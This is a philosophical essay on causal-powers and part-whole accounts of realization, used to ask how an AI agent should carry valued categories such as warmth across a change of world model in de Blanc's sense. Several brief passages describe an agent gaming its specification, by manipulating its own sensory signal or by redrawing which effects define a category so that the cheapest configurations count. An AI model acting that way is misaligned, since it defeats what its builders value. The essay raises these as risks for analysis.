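# Causal-powers accounts of realization as a test of what falls under a valued category

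## What is a realizer, and why does a change of world model call for a test of one?

In metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, a lower-level property realizes a higher-level one when having the first makes it the case that something has the second. The lower-level property is then called the realizer of the higher-level one. A property is any way a thing can be, such as weighing a kilogram, being hard or being in pain. Levels run upwards from physics, so an arrangement of molecules is at a lower level than hardness, and a pattern of firing neurons is at a lower level than pain. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, traces this use of "realization" to a 1960 paper by Hilary Putnam. Much of the early debate was about the mind, particularly how creatures with very different brains could share a mental state.

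Many accounts explain realization in terms of causal powers. A causal power is a contribution that having a property makes, or could make, to causing an effect in given circumstances. For example, sharpness helps a knife cut when someone draws it across a loaf, and the knife has that power even while it lies in a drawer. On one such account, the subset account, a realizer has all the causal powers of the property it realizes, and usually more.

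These accounts bear on a problem for any agent that values things under high-level descriptions. Suppose an agent values warmth, and then learns that its picture of the microscopic world was mistaken. The new picture contains configurations of matter that nobody could have described in the old one, and the agent has to decide which of them count as warm. A principled rule would help, but it is far from obvious that any account of realization supplies one.

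### One type, many make-ups

A drawer with two waiter's corkscrews and one winged corkscrew contains three tokens of the type corkscrew. A token is a particular instance, and a type is the kind it belongs to. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction with the numerals 1 1 2, which are three tokens of two types.) All three tokens in the drawer are corkscrews because each can draw a cork from a bottle when a person screws it in and pulls. A tool that does this can be made of steel or aluminium, so corkscrews look multiply realizable, which means that one higher-level property can have physically different realizers. A property's realizer set is the set of all its realizers.

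Lawrence Shapiro, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that a steel and an aluminium corkscrew are the same realization because they do not differ in any property that matters to removing corks. He then poses a dilemma. If two supposed realizers share their causally relevant properties, there is only one realization. If they do not, few laws hold of both, and those few are dull, such as "every mousetrap can catch mice". The first possibility is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether a thing belongs to the category, since both corkscrews belong however they are counted. The second is more worrying, because if the members of a category share almost nothing beyond the effect that defines it, an agent might reasonably wonder why it valued them all alike.

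Pain is the example that made multiple realizability famous. Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) considers the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to name a state that mammal, reptile and octopus brains can all be in, since Putnam has no doubt that octopuses feel pain. It must also be a state that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Because the theory covers every psychological state, it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals. Putnam grants that evolution sometimes converges, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are nearly identical structures that evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thinks it very unlikely that convergence has gone so far for every mental state. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about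 what biology will find. Kim notes that later writers turned it into the conceptual claim that nothing in the specification of a mental property restricts its physical implementation.

*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) extends the argument beyond the mind. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills, or by signing a check. Each exchange is a physical event with some true physical description. Token physicalism is Fodor's name for the claim that all the events the sciences talk about are physical events. Type physicalism is the stronger claim that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property, and the example of money makes that hard to believe. A physical description that covered all monetary exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", because it would have to list beads moving in this way, or paper in that way, or ink going onto a slip,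 and so on with no apparent end. Token physicalism can thus be true even if physics has no ready-made predicate for the category, in which case the criterion for which physical events are monetary exchanges must come from somewhere else.

### Roles and what fills them

In the early accounts, that criterion is a causal role, a pattern of typical causes and effects. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, explains the idea with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically causes the lock to open when gently pulled. One can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. Someone who takes it apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which causes the lock to open when pulled. Alignment of the slots fills the role, so for locks of this sort it is the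 state of being unlocked. In a lock with another mechanism, something else might fill the same role.

The role of pain is harder to write down, because some of pain's typical effects are other mental states, which are also defined by their roles. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, shows why this need not be circular. A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and recounts what each of them did. The names are new to the listeners and get their meaning from the story. X is whoever did the X deeds, in concert with whoever did the Y deeds and whoever did the Z deeds. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, then in Lewis's terms they realize the detective's theory. Lewis also allows for near misses. If the detective puts a visit to the attic at 11:17 when it took place at 11:37, nobody strictly fits the story,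 but the names still refer to the trio that comes nearest, provided it comes near enough and no other trio comes equally near.

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, gives the definition in its barest form. Let B be a domain of lower-level properties. To have the higher-level property E is to have some property P in B such that

- C₁, …, Cₙ cause something to have P, and
- P causes F₁, …, Fₘ,

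where the Cs and Fs are the causes and effects that define E. Any P that meets this specification is a realizer of E. Being a gene, for example, is being whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring, and DNA turned out to do that. Nothing in the definition limits E to one realizer. Pain has three in Kim's earlier paper, where one neural state realizes it in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians.

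Putnam's own version is more abstract. He describes an organism by a machine table, which lists the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output for each combination of internal state and sensory input. The table defines the internal states only by their place in the pattern of transitions, with no physical description. On the reading in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, a brain realizes such a table when the relations among the brain's states mirror those among the table's states.

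Lewis and the functionalists who followed Putnam disagree about what the word "pain" names. Lewis thinks it names the state that fills the causal role, so human pain is one neural state and octopus pain may be another. The functionalists think it names the property of having some state that fills the role. This disagreement makes little difference to which configurations fall under the category. It matters more that Lewis requires only that a state typically have the causes and effects in question. A total paralytic can therefore be in pain without ever wincing, because states of that type usually produce winces. If we instead tested each token state by what it can cause in the body that has it, the paralytic's pain might fail the test.

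### Carrying values to a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) poses a formal version of the question of what fills a role, applied to artificial agents. Such an agent predicts the results of its actions with a world model, a representation of the states the world can be in and how they change. It ranks outcomes with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its world model is based on classical physics, and in that model temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its utility function no longer has anything to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

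Philosophers of science had long treated temperature as a case of multiple realizability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, temperature is a somewhat different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, though it contains no molecules. An agent whose rule for warmth mentioned molecules would not know how to apply it to a vacuum, even before taking quantum mechanics into account.

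De Blanc proposes to handle the crisis by translating the agent's utility function into the new model. Defining utility over the agent's own percepts would avoid the crisis, since percepts survive any change of model, but he finds this unsatisfactory. The agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and a sensory signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set of states in the new one. The utility function is U: O₀ → ℝ. De Blanc looks for a map φ: O₁ → O₀ that assigns an old state to each new one. The composition U∘φ is then a utility function on the new states, which gives a new state s the utility of its old counterpart, U(φ(s)).

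De Blanc does not speak of realization, but the connection takes only a few lines to derive. Let C be a valued category, a set of old states to which U assigns value, such as those in which the room is warm. The new states that φ sends into C are

R(C) = {s ∈ O₁ : φ(s) ∈ C}.

Choosing a translation map φ amounts to choosing realizers. Putting s in R(C) means holding that the room is warm when the world is in state s. This is the same as holding that being in s realizes the room's being warm, so R(C) is the set of realizers that φ gives to C. Conversely, anyone who assigns every new state to exactly one old state, as a realizer of it, has completely specified φ.

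Composition doesn't help an agent choose a map from the new model to the old one. Suppose the old model has two states, warm with utility 1 and cold with utility 0, and the new model has ten. Each of the ten can map to warm or cold, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible maps, and each yields a well-defined utility function. One map sends all ten states to warm, so an agent that adopted it would lose no utility by switching off the heating.

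De Blanc's own φ is stochastic and gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so membership in a realizer set becomes a matter of degree. A new state might map to warm with probability 0.7 and to cold with probability 0.3, which would give it a utility of 0.7 in the example.

A state of a world model includes everything the model describes, while warmth or pain usually depends on a small part of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between a core realizer, which is the particular state that fills the role, and a total realizer, which is that state together with the others that make up the surrounding pattern. A complete state of the new model contains a total realizer and much that is irrelevant. A usable test would presumably apply to configurations inside the state, and φ would follow from the results.

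### Four demands on a test

We therefore still need a rule for choosing among the 1,024 maps, or among the far larger number for any realistic model. To be non-arbitrary, the rule should meet four demands.

1. It gives a verdict on each configuration that the new model can describe.
2. It excludes gerrymandered classes, whose members somebody has merely lumped together.
3. It admits realizers that nobody has met before.
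4. Its verdicts do not depend on the labels of the states, or on which verdict anyone wants.

The test must return a verdict for every state because U∘φ is undefined wherever φ is undefined, and an agent cannot rank plans that lead to such states. Either "no" or a probability counts as a verdict.

A bare list would meet that demand. A defender of brain states can say that pain is the human state or the reptile state or the Martian state, and nothing else. Putnam dismisses this move as ad hoc, but Kim fairly objects that unease about a disjunction is not an argument against it. Fodor offers more of an argument, suggesting that a genuine kind is one that figures in laws. The events in which something travels to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower form a class with an exact boundary, but as far as anyone knows, no law of any science applies to them as members of that class. Fodor admits that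 people who disagree about kinds will probably disagree about laws too, and for the same reasons, so the examples of this second demand are clearer than its principle.

Lists work less well for unfamiliar realizers. A list of the exchanges people have made with beads, paper and ink does not help us identify the next currency. Lewis responded to multiple realizability by relativizing realizers, so that pain has one realizer per kind of nervous system, just as a lottery has one winning number per week. Human pain and octopus pain can then have different realizers without contradiction. But a wholly new kind of configuration must still be tested against the role, because no earlier identification covers it.

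Defining a category by a role allows new kinds of things to qualify, but it risks including too much. Putnam notes that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He therefore restricts which machine tables count, and adds that no organism capable of pain may have parts that separately have the same kind of organization. He says this condition is meant to keep swarms of bees from counting as single subjects of pain. That may well be the right result, but Putnam chose it first and wrote the condition to secure it, which the fourth demand forbids.

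The other half of the fourth demand, about labels, comes from de Blanc. He requires that the structure of the two models determine φ, so that renaming the states changes nothing, and he tried this on a toy model of a corridor. It is easy to check that a test doesn't depend on labels, but much harder to check that it doesn't depend on the wanted verdict, because every role-filler account requires somebody to decide which of a property's many causes and effects define it and which are incidental. Kim concedes that in practice this boundary is vague and shifting. That is tolerable for a philosopher reconstructing the concept of a gene, but an agent that first worked out which configurations were easiest to produce could then draw the boundary so that those configurations qualified.

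The agent must also still be able to identify the causes and effects in the new model. Putnam takes the physical realization of the sense organs and motor organs as given, although the inputs, like the internal states, are defined only by the table. De Blanc likewise keeps the agent's input and output symbols the same in both models. If the role of warmth includes speeding up atoms, and the new model has no atoms, that part of the role needs translating before anything can fill the role.

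## How does the subset account decide what counts as a realizer?

On the subset account, a lower-level property P realizes a higher-level property M when the causal powers of M are among those of P. In *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl names Jessica Wilson, Sydney Shoemaker and Lenny Clapp as the account's explicit defenders, although Shoemaker credits the idea to Michael Watkins. Differences between their versions sometimes change which configurations count as realizers.

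The subset account needs only an ordinary notion of causal powers. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so these two features give it different powers. Wilson (2024) argues in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* that even philosophers who think causation is just regularity can accept powers in this sense.

Write Pow(P) for the set of causal powers that a thing has in virtue of having P, and let S be the set of powers that defines a category. The account then yields the rule

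R(S) = {P : S ⊆ Pow(P)}.

R(S) contains every lower-level property that has all the powers in S, whatever other powers it has. A configuration passes the subset test if it has a property in R(S). For the category of things that have M, S is Pow(M). Unlike the realizer set R(C) of the previous section, R(S) does not depend on a translation map that somebody has already chosen, so it could help an agent choose one.

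S must not be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so if pain had no causal powers, every property would pass the test for pain, including the hardness of a stone.

### Pain with two powers

Towl illustrates the account with a property P₁ that has six powers, A to F, and a property M that has only E and F. Towl's other example is pain, which makes a creature avoid the painful stimulus and show signs of discomfort such as wincing. In humans, the example supposes, the realizer is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. C-fibre firing has both of pain's powers and several that have nothing to do with pain. We can put the two examples together, with one power (D) added to make up the six:

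- A: drive a current through an electrode
- B: activate the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the brain
- C: make a cell body take up a biological tracer
- D: warm the surrounding tissue slightly
- E: make the creature avoid the stimulus
- F: make the creature show signs of discomfort

We can add two states that are not in Towl's paper. One belongs to a Martian with a hydraulic nervous system. This state has E and F, and it can also raise the pressure in a neighbouring tube (G) and move the needle of a pressure gauge (H). The other is a purely spinal reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove without any sign of discomfort.

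| State | Causal powers | Powers missing from S = {E, F} | Realizes pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-fibre firing (P₁) | A, B, C, D, E, F | none | yes |
| Martian hydraulic state (P₂) | E, F, G, H | none | yes |
| Spinal reflex (P₃) | A, C, D, E | F | no |

A state's overall resemblance to a known realizer does not affect whether it passes. The Martian state passes although it shares only two of C-fibre firing's six powers, while the reflex shares four and fails.

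The table also shows why a realizer is enough for the property it realizes. Anything whose C-fibres are firing has all the powers from A to F, so it has E and F. If being in pain is just having E and F, that thing is in pain. Realizers can differ because S places no restriction on the remaining powers. A Martian can be in pain without a cingulate cortex or anything else an electrode could detect. Towl adds that C-fibre firing explains why one particular human winces, whereas pain explains why the human and the Martian both do.

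However, the account guarantees only that the two share E and F. Shapiro's worry that the members of a category might share only the dull effect that defines it therefore still stands, and how serious it is depends on how rich S is.

The verdicts are very sensitive to S. If we drop F, the reflex realizes pain. If we add B, the Martian doesn't. In general, adding a power to S can remove realizers but never introduce new ones:

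if S ⊆ S′, then R(S′) ⊆ R(S).

The six powers from A to F can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways, including the empty combination. Half of these contain E, and 16 contain both E and F. Each further power added to S halves the number of combinations that contain all of S. An agent could therefore manipulate the test, much as it could Kim's definition, by leaving a power out of S.

### Powers that depend on other properties

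Most properties can do very little alone, although listing causal powers as letters makes them look self-contained. A knife-shaped thing can cut wood only if it is also hard, and a knife made of wax will bend. It is therefore unclear whether being knife-shaped has the power to cut wood.

According to Shoemaker, a property can give a thing a conditional power. Gibb explains the idea in detail in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization*. A steel knife has the power to cut wood "simpliciter", which means that it will cut wood if someone applies it with enough force. Its shape and material together give it that power, and each contributes a conditional power. Being knife-shaped gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is made of steel, and being made of steel gives it the power to cut wood if it is knife-shaped. Being knife-shaped also gives it the power to leave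 a knife-shaped dent in wax if it is made of wood. Nobody will ever finish a complete list of these powers, because it would have to cover every combination of other properties that a knife-shaped thing could have. The subset test doesn't need such a list, because we only have to check whether P has the powers in S.

Conditional powers help with Lewis's paralytic, who is in pain but cannot wince. Suppose F is the power to cause wincing if the creature has working motor nerves and muscles. The paralytic's neural state has that power, so the state passes the test. But allowing a similar conditional power for knives would be a mistake. A wooden toy knife has the power to cut timber if it is made of steel, but an agent that values tools for cutting timber has no use for the toy. So for each power in S, somebody has to decide whether to include it in conditional form, and on what conditions.

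A warm stone would make a person wince if someone connected it, through a thermometer and some wiring, to the person's facial muscles, but we would not want to conclude that the stone's warmth has one of the powers of pain. Shoemaker's criterion of identity for conditional powers, which Gibb quotes, avoids this conclusion by counting two conditional powers as the same only if they are powers to do the same thing, conditional on the same set of properties. The stone's power depends on a thermometer and wiring, so it is not F. But the Martian state causes wincing only if the Martian's pipes are intact, so on a strict reading its power is not F either. To admit the Martian and exclude the stone, we would have to describe the conditions loosely enough to cover both nerves and pipes, but not so loosely that they cover the wiring.

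### Proper subsets, and powers that look backwards

Pineda and Vicente, in *Shoemaker's analysis of realization*, quote Shoemaker's 2001 definition, on which X realizes Y if and only if the conditional powers that Y bestows are a subset of those that X bestows and X is not a conjunctive property with Y as one of its conjuncts. Without the second condition, being red and square would realize being red. Shoemaker adds that if Y is multiply realizable, its powers are a proper subset of each realizer's, so each realizer has at least one power that Y lacks. For example, if pain had all six powers of C-fibre firing, the Martian state could realize it only by having all six as well, including the power to activate a cingulate cortex.

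The version Gibb discusses always requires a proper subset, and requires the same object to have both properties. Shoemaker holds that properties that bestow the same conditional powers are one property. A lower-level property with exactly the powers of pain would therefore be pain, so it could not realize pain. Whether the subset is proper matters for whether pain is reducible to something physical, but not for membership. A configuration with exactly the powers in S has everything the category requires, so the rule for R(S) uses ⊆ and does not require a proper subset.

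A larger disagreement concerns causes. In Kim's definition of a realizer, P had to have the right causes as well as the right effects. Shoemaker calls a property's contributions to effects its forward-looking causal features, and calls facts about what can cause something to have the property its backward-looking ones. The 2001 definition used only the forward-looking features. In 2007 Shoemaker added the backward-looking features, with the inclusion running the other way:

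- the forward-looking features of M are a subset of those of P, and
- the backward-looking features of P are a subset of those of M.

Colours show why the second inclusion is reversed. Whatever makes a thing scarlet also makes it red, but a thing can become red without becoming scarlet, so red has more possible causes than scarlet. Pineda and Vicente explain that Shoemaker added this clause because of an objection from the philosopher Richard Boyd. Two substances might behave identically yet differ because one results from combining A with B and the other from combining C with D, so their forward-looking features alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

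Adding backward-looking features undermined the explanation of why a realizer suffices for what it realizes. Brian McLaughlin pointed out that a thing with all the features in a set has those in any subset, but need not have those in a larger set. Pain can result from whatever sets off the Martian's hydraulics, as well as from whatever sets off C-fibres. C-fibre firing therefore lacks some of pain's backward-looking features, so having it no longer guarantees having everything that makes up pain on the 2007 view. Shoemaker (2011) presents *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* as partly a correction of earlier work on realization, and Pineda and Vicente report that Shoemaker returned to forward-looking features alone. Shoemaker now answers Boyd by denying that two different substances could share all their forward-looking powers, since substances that did would break down into the same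 constituents and so would be the same substance.

Pineda and Vicente consider backward-looking features redundant. If tissue damage can cause pain, then causing pain is a forward-looking power of tissue damage, and we do not need to record the same fact again under pain. Leaving it out is reasonable in a complete inventory of the world's powers, but it can matter in a test that examines one configuration at a time. Suppose a drug produces a neural state that makes people wince and avoid the needle, and that no injury could produce. The state is pain under the forward-looking test, while it might not be under a definition that lists tissue damage among pain's causes. Many people would call it pain too. But an agent might value something partly for how it came about, as people do with an original painting, and the forward-looking test would miss that part of the value unless the object's history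 affected what the object could do.

### Wilson's schema

Shoemaker's definition compares types of power, whereas Wilson (2011), in *Non-Reductive Realization and the Powers-Based Subset Strategy*, compares token powers, the particular powers that one thing has on one occasion. Wilson requires the token powers of a realized state on a given occasion to be a proper subset of those of the state that realizes it. Suppose Anna burns a finger and her C-fibres fire. Her pain and the firing both have the power to make her pull her hand away, and on Wilson's view these are one and the same power. Wilson insists on this identity because of the causal exclusion problem, the worry that the physical cause of an action makes any mental cause redundant.

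The condition became part of a schema that Wilson calls Weak Emergence. It is weak in that it is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything depends completely on the physical. In the letters used here, a token feature M is weakly emergent from a token feature P on a given occasion just in case, on that occasion,

1. M cotemporally materially depends on P, and
2. M has a non-empty proper subset of the token powers of P.

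P is a feature of a whole micro-configuration, such as an arrangement of atoms, not of any single atom. An occasion can be an instant or an interval. If both clauses hold of even one token, Wilson thinks it reasonable to call its type weakly emergent, as long as that type isn't also strongly emergent (explained below).

The first clause requires M to depend on P at the time. This means that a large-scale thing has no matter beyond that of the physical configuration that makes it up at that moment. It also means that M has a lawlike connection to its base features. In every possible world with laws of nature relevantly like ours, M occurs only if one of its base features occurs, and whenever one of them occurs, M occurs with it.

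In the second clause, "non-empty" excludes features that have no effects, and "proper" ensures that M's set of powers differs from P's. Wilson argues that having fewer powers can make a feature causally distinctive. If a different physical state had realized Wilson's thirst, Wilson would still have reached for the Fresca, so the powers of thirst made the difference to the reaching, without the realizer's extra powers. In Strong Emergence, by contrast, M has at least one token power that P lacks. If pain were strongly emergent in every creature that felt it, no physical state would have all of pain's powers, and a subset test that required all of them would reject every brain.

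The subset test includes only the second of Wilson's clauses, stated in terms of types. Without the first, it counts Anna's burn as a realizer of pain, when the burn is only a cause. The burn makes her C-fibres fire, and the firing makes her wince and pull her hand away. The burn therefore has the powers to make her do both, so Pow(burn) includes E and F, along with other powers, such as raising a blister. McLaughlin raises the same general difficulty for Shoemaker's definition, which allows instances of a realizer to cause instances of the property they are supposed to constitute. Wilson's first clause excludes the burn, because a person under local anaesthetic can have the burn without the pain. Shoemaker's identity criterion might exclude it too, since a burn causes wincing only if the sensory nerves work, but this relies on the strict reading that also excluded the Martian.

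An agent cannot simply add the first clause to its test. To apply it to an unfamiliar configuration, the agent would have to know whether pain always accompanies configurations of that kind, which is what it was trying to find out. Gibb makes a similar complaint about a proposal to add to the definition that having the realizer entails having the realized property. The new clause alone would then decide what counts as a realizer, and comparing powers would add nothing. Wilson aims to explain how a feature that we already recognize can depend on physical features and still have effects of its own. The schema need not identify new instances of that feature to do this.

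A further difficulty with token powers is that a Martian and Anna share none, because they are different individuals. We can ask whether the Martian's state has the same token powers as the Martian's pain only if we already grant that the Martian is in pain. To decide whether it is in pain, we have to ask whether its state has powers of the same types as those that define pain. So Pow(P) in the subset test has to be a set of types.

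### What changes in the role-filler view

Shoemaker rejects the functionalists' version of the role-filler view, in which pain is the property of having some state that fills the role. One reason is that this version suggests the state does all the causing, so that C-fibre firing makes Anna wince and her pain contributes nothing. On the subset account, pain itself has causal powers, which it shares with its realizer. Kim replied that this assumes what needed proof. Someone who believes that mental states have no effects will ask for evidence that pain has any powers to share. Kim's objection matters here because, as the stone example showed, a test for a property without powers admits everything.

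Kim also thought that the role-filler view explains more. Suppose we know that Jones's C-fibres are firing, and that in creatures like Jones tissue damage tends to cause such firing, which tends to cause winces and groans. If pain is defined as a state with those causes and effects, it follows that Jones is in pain. Apart from the definition, this argument uses only physical or neural facts. The corresponding argument on the subset account relies on the premise that pain's powers are a subset of those of C-fibre firing. Kim took that to be an empirical claim about pain, which would need a huge research project to establish.

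The objection is a good one against a metaphysician who wants to derive facts about pain from facts about neurons. But an agent that has already written S into the definition of its category can check whether S ⊆ Pow(P) by studying P alone, and the argument about Jones works much as it did for Kim. The resulting test is very close to Kim's definition of a realizer, with the causes removed. It also has the same problem as Kim's, because somebody still has to decide which effects are definitive and belong in S.

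Towl brings the two views closer still by suggesting that a realizer is also defined by a causal role, but a much fuller one. The role of a piece of neural tissue includes its reactions to dyes, heat and electrical probes as well as its effects on behaviour. Towl draws an analogy with an outfielder in baseball, whose role includes catching fly balls, although catching fly balls does not make someone an outfielder. On this picture, the subset test is whether the fuller role includes all of the shorter one.

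A configuration must have every power in S to count as a realizer. This test is stricter than Lewis's, which allows for exceptions and near misses. If S contains ten powers and a configuration has only nine of them, it fails, even if nothing else in the world comes closer. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide how near is near enough, but a single mistaken entry in S could leave a category with no members.

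## Must a realizer be a property of the same thing?

Anna has both the pain and the C-fibre firing that realizes it, and the subset account compares the powers that each gives her. But scientists often explain what a thing can do by citing the properties of its parts, even though no part could do it alone. The philosopher Carl Gillett thinks that these explanations describe realization too, and that the subset account cannot accommodate them. If he is right, an agent that looks for one property with all the powers in S may be looking for the wrong sort of thing.

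Gillett calls an account flat if it imposes two conditions, and attributes both to Kim and Shoemaker. Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, give them in terms of property instances, such as Anna's pain or the hardness of one particular diamond:

- X realizes Y only if the same individual has both X and Y.
- X realizes Y only if X contributes powers that match the ones that individuate Y, whatever other powers X contributes.

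Powers individuate a property when having them makes it the property it is. The subset account meets the second condition by definition. Kim's role-filler view meets it too, because a state that fills the role of pain must have the powers the role requires.

### Hard diamonds and soft definitions

Hardness gives a diamond the power to scratch glass. The diamond is hard because of the way its carbon atoms bond and align, and Gillett takes these properties and relations of the atoms to realize its hardness. Both flat conditions then fail. The hardness belongs to the diamond, but the bonds belong to its atoms, none of which is hard. The bonds also give each atom the power to hold its neighbours in place, which is different from the power to scratch glass.

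Neurons provide a similar case. A potassium channel is a gate in a neuron's membrane that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks other ions. It is made of several protein sub-units. When the nearby electric charge changes, the sub-units shift position and together form the gate. Each sub-unit can shift, but only the whole channel can let ions through. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that the sub-units' properties share no powers with the property they realize.

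Gillett's alternative is the dimensioned account, on which properties of a thing's parts can realize a property of the whole. Instances of properties or relations F₁, …, Fₙ realize an instance of G in an individual s, under conditions $, if and only if

- s has the powers that individuate an instance of G,
- s has those powers in virtue of the powers that F₁, …, Fₙ contribute, under $, to s or to its constituents, and
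- the converse does not hold.

The definition allows many realizers at once because no single bond makes a diamond hard. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so n can be very large. The definition includes relations because the atoms' own properties are not enough to make the diamond hard. Graphite also consists of carbon atoms, but they bond in a different arrangement, and graphite is soft enough to write with. The phrase "to s or to its constituents" also lets the definition cover flat cases, in which a property of s contributes powers directly to s.

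The conditions $ are background conditions such as temperature and pressure. Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, gives the example of the light-sensitive proteins in the eye. Each protein absorbs its own range of wavelengths only at certain temperatures, because heat changes its shape.

"In virtue of" means a noncausal kind of determination. Causes take time, are wholly distinct from their effects and usually transfer energy to them, but the bonds between a diamond's atoms make it hard without any delay. This requirement excludes Anna's burn, which passed the subset test for pain although it only caused the pain. The last clause makes the relation run one way, as it does in the diamond, whose hardness does not make its atoms bond.

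Aizawa's simplest example comes from chemistry. In a molecule of hydrogen fluoride, the fluorine atom attracts electrons more strongly than the hydrogen atom does, so the fluorine end is more negative. Chemists call this imbalance of charge the molecule's dipole moment. In a larger molecule each bond has a dipole of its own, with a size and a direction, and the dipole moment of the whole is their vector sum. We can therefore write down the realizer set for the property of having no dipole moment. If K is an arrangement of atoms whose bonds have the dipoles d₁, …, dₘ, the set is

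{K : d₁ + … + dₘ = 0}.

Hydrogen, oxygen and benzene molecules are all nonpolar. Two equal bond dipoles of size d at an angle θ add up to 2d cos(θ/2). The sum is zero in carbon dioxide, whose bonds point in opposite directions, and about 1.2d in water, whose bonds are 104.5° apart.

This is the sort of rule that an agent needs. It applies even to molecules that no chemist has made, and relabelling the atoms does not affect it. But the rule comes from chemistry, and Gillett's definition implies only that some such rule exists.

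### Can an instance be multiply realized?

Polger and Shapiro (2008), in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, argue that the dimensioned account leads to a contradiction. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only property instances have realizers, and some of them do.
2. Some of the things that have realizers are multiply realized.
3. No property instance is multiply realized.

The first two premises imply that some property instances are multiply realized, which contradicts the third. Polger and Shapiro attribute the first premise to Gillett, who defines realization as a relation between instances. They regard the third as trivial because an instance happens only once, so it cannot happen in several different ways.

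The argument is valid, but Gillett does not need the first premise. Endicott (2010), in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, proposes that both properties and their instances have realizers. Kim had treated supervenience in the same way, where one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. He defined it for properties, then said that an event, x's having F, supervenes on x's having G if G is a supervenience base for F. Endicott also starts with properties. On his account, the bonds in a particular diamond realize its hardness because properties of that kind form a realization base for hardness in general. Hardness can then have many realizers, even if each instance has only one.

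Even the third premise is somewhat doubtful, since the neural realizer of a single pain might change while the pain lasts. Polger and Shapiro mention this possibility and reply that an account limited to such cases would be incomplete. That is true, but Aizawa's definition of multiple realization is not limited to them. It requires only that two instances of G, whether in the same individual or in different ones, have different sets of realizers at the same scientific level.

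The contradiction doesn't affect the realizer sets an agent needs, because these belong to hardness in general and not to any single instance of it. But Polger and Shapiro's own proposal would change what the sets contain. They think realizers should be concrete physical things, because only objects, not their properties, do anything. On their view, the diamond itself realizes hardness.

### Does the diamond beg the question?

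Polger and Shapiro also accuse Gillett of begging the question. On a flat account, the properties of single atoms are not candidates for realizing hardness, since they lack its powers. So the diamond is a counterexample only for someone who already believes that those properties realize its hardness.

This seems right, because a flat theorist can offer a different realizer. The diamond itself has the structural property of consisting of carbon atoms bonded and aligned in a certain way. This property gives the diamond the power to scratch glass, so both flat conditions hold. Gillett calls the property COMBO and rejects it, partly because COMBO, as a property of the whole diamond, must in turn depend on properties of smaller things, such as quarks. Endicott, in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, replies that this dependence gives the parts a role in the account without removing COMBO's role.

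Gillett's other reason is simplicity. Neuroscientists explain a potassium channel by describing its sub-units. Gillett finds it "almost perversely profligate" to add a further property, that of being made up of those sub-units. Endicott answers that the extra property is useful when we compare different sciences. Electrical engineers also work with voltage-sensitive gates. To say what an electronic gate and an ion channel have in common, it helps to identify a property of each whole device that fills the same role.

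Aizawa and Gillett also accuse the other side of begging the question. Kim argued that a property with very different realizers cannot figure in laws, because its instances would differ in their powers as much as the realizers do. He assumes that an instance takes its powers from its realizer, as the second flat condition suggests. On the dimensioned account, parts with quite different powers can give their wholes exactly the same powers.

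Neither side can use the diamond to refute the other without assuming its own view of what may count as a realizer. Scientific usage will not settle the matter either, because, as Robert Wilson (2004) observes in *Realization*, cognitive scientists hardly ever use the concept except when they talk to philosophers or place their work in a wider setting.

An agent can leave open whether COMBO exists, but it must examine whole arrangements of particles. Suppose its new world model describes only single particles and their relations. If the agent tests each particle's properties separately, it will find that no particle has the power to scratch glass, and it will conclude that nothing in the new world is hard.

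### One phrase for many relations

Polger and Shapiro's objection to the words "in virtue of" in Gillett's definition is more serious. Grains of sand contribute to a pile in one way, and a gas molecule's kinetic energy contributes to the temperature of the gas in another. The carbon atoms in a diamond and the lever and screw of a corkscrew may contribute in yet other ways. Gillett's definition covers all of these with one phrase. Polger and Shapiro object that calling the atoms' properties realizers then only repeats that the diamond's hardness depends on them. It is like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

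Endicott wants a part-whole theory of realization but largely accepts this criticism. *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization* points out that without an explanation of "in virtue of", the definition is compatible with emergentism. An emergentist can agree that the parts determine what the whole is like, but say they do so by brute laws that nobody could explain. In 2007 Gillett replaced the phrase with a more elaborate one. The powers of the parts must "comprise" those of the whole, which they do when the mechanisms grounded by the parts' powers together "implement" those grounded by the whole's powers. Endicott objects that Gillett never defines "implement", which philosophers often use to mean "realize".

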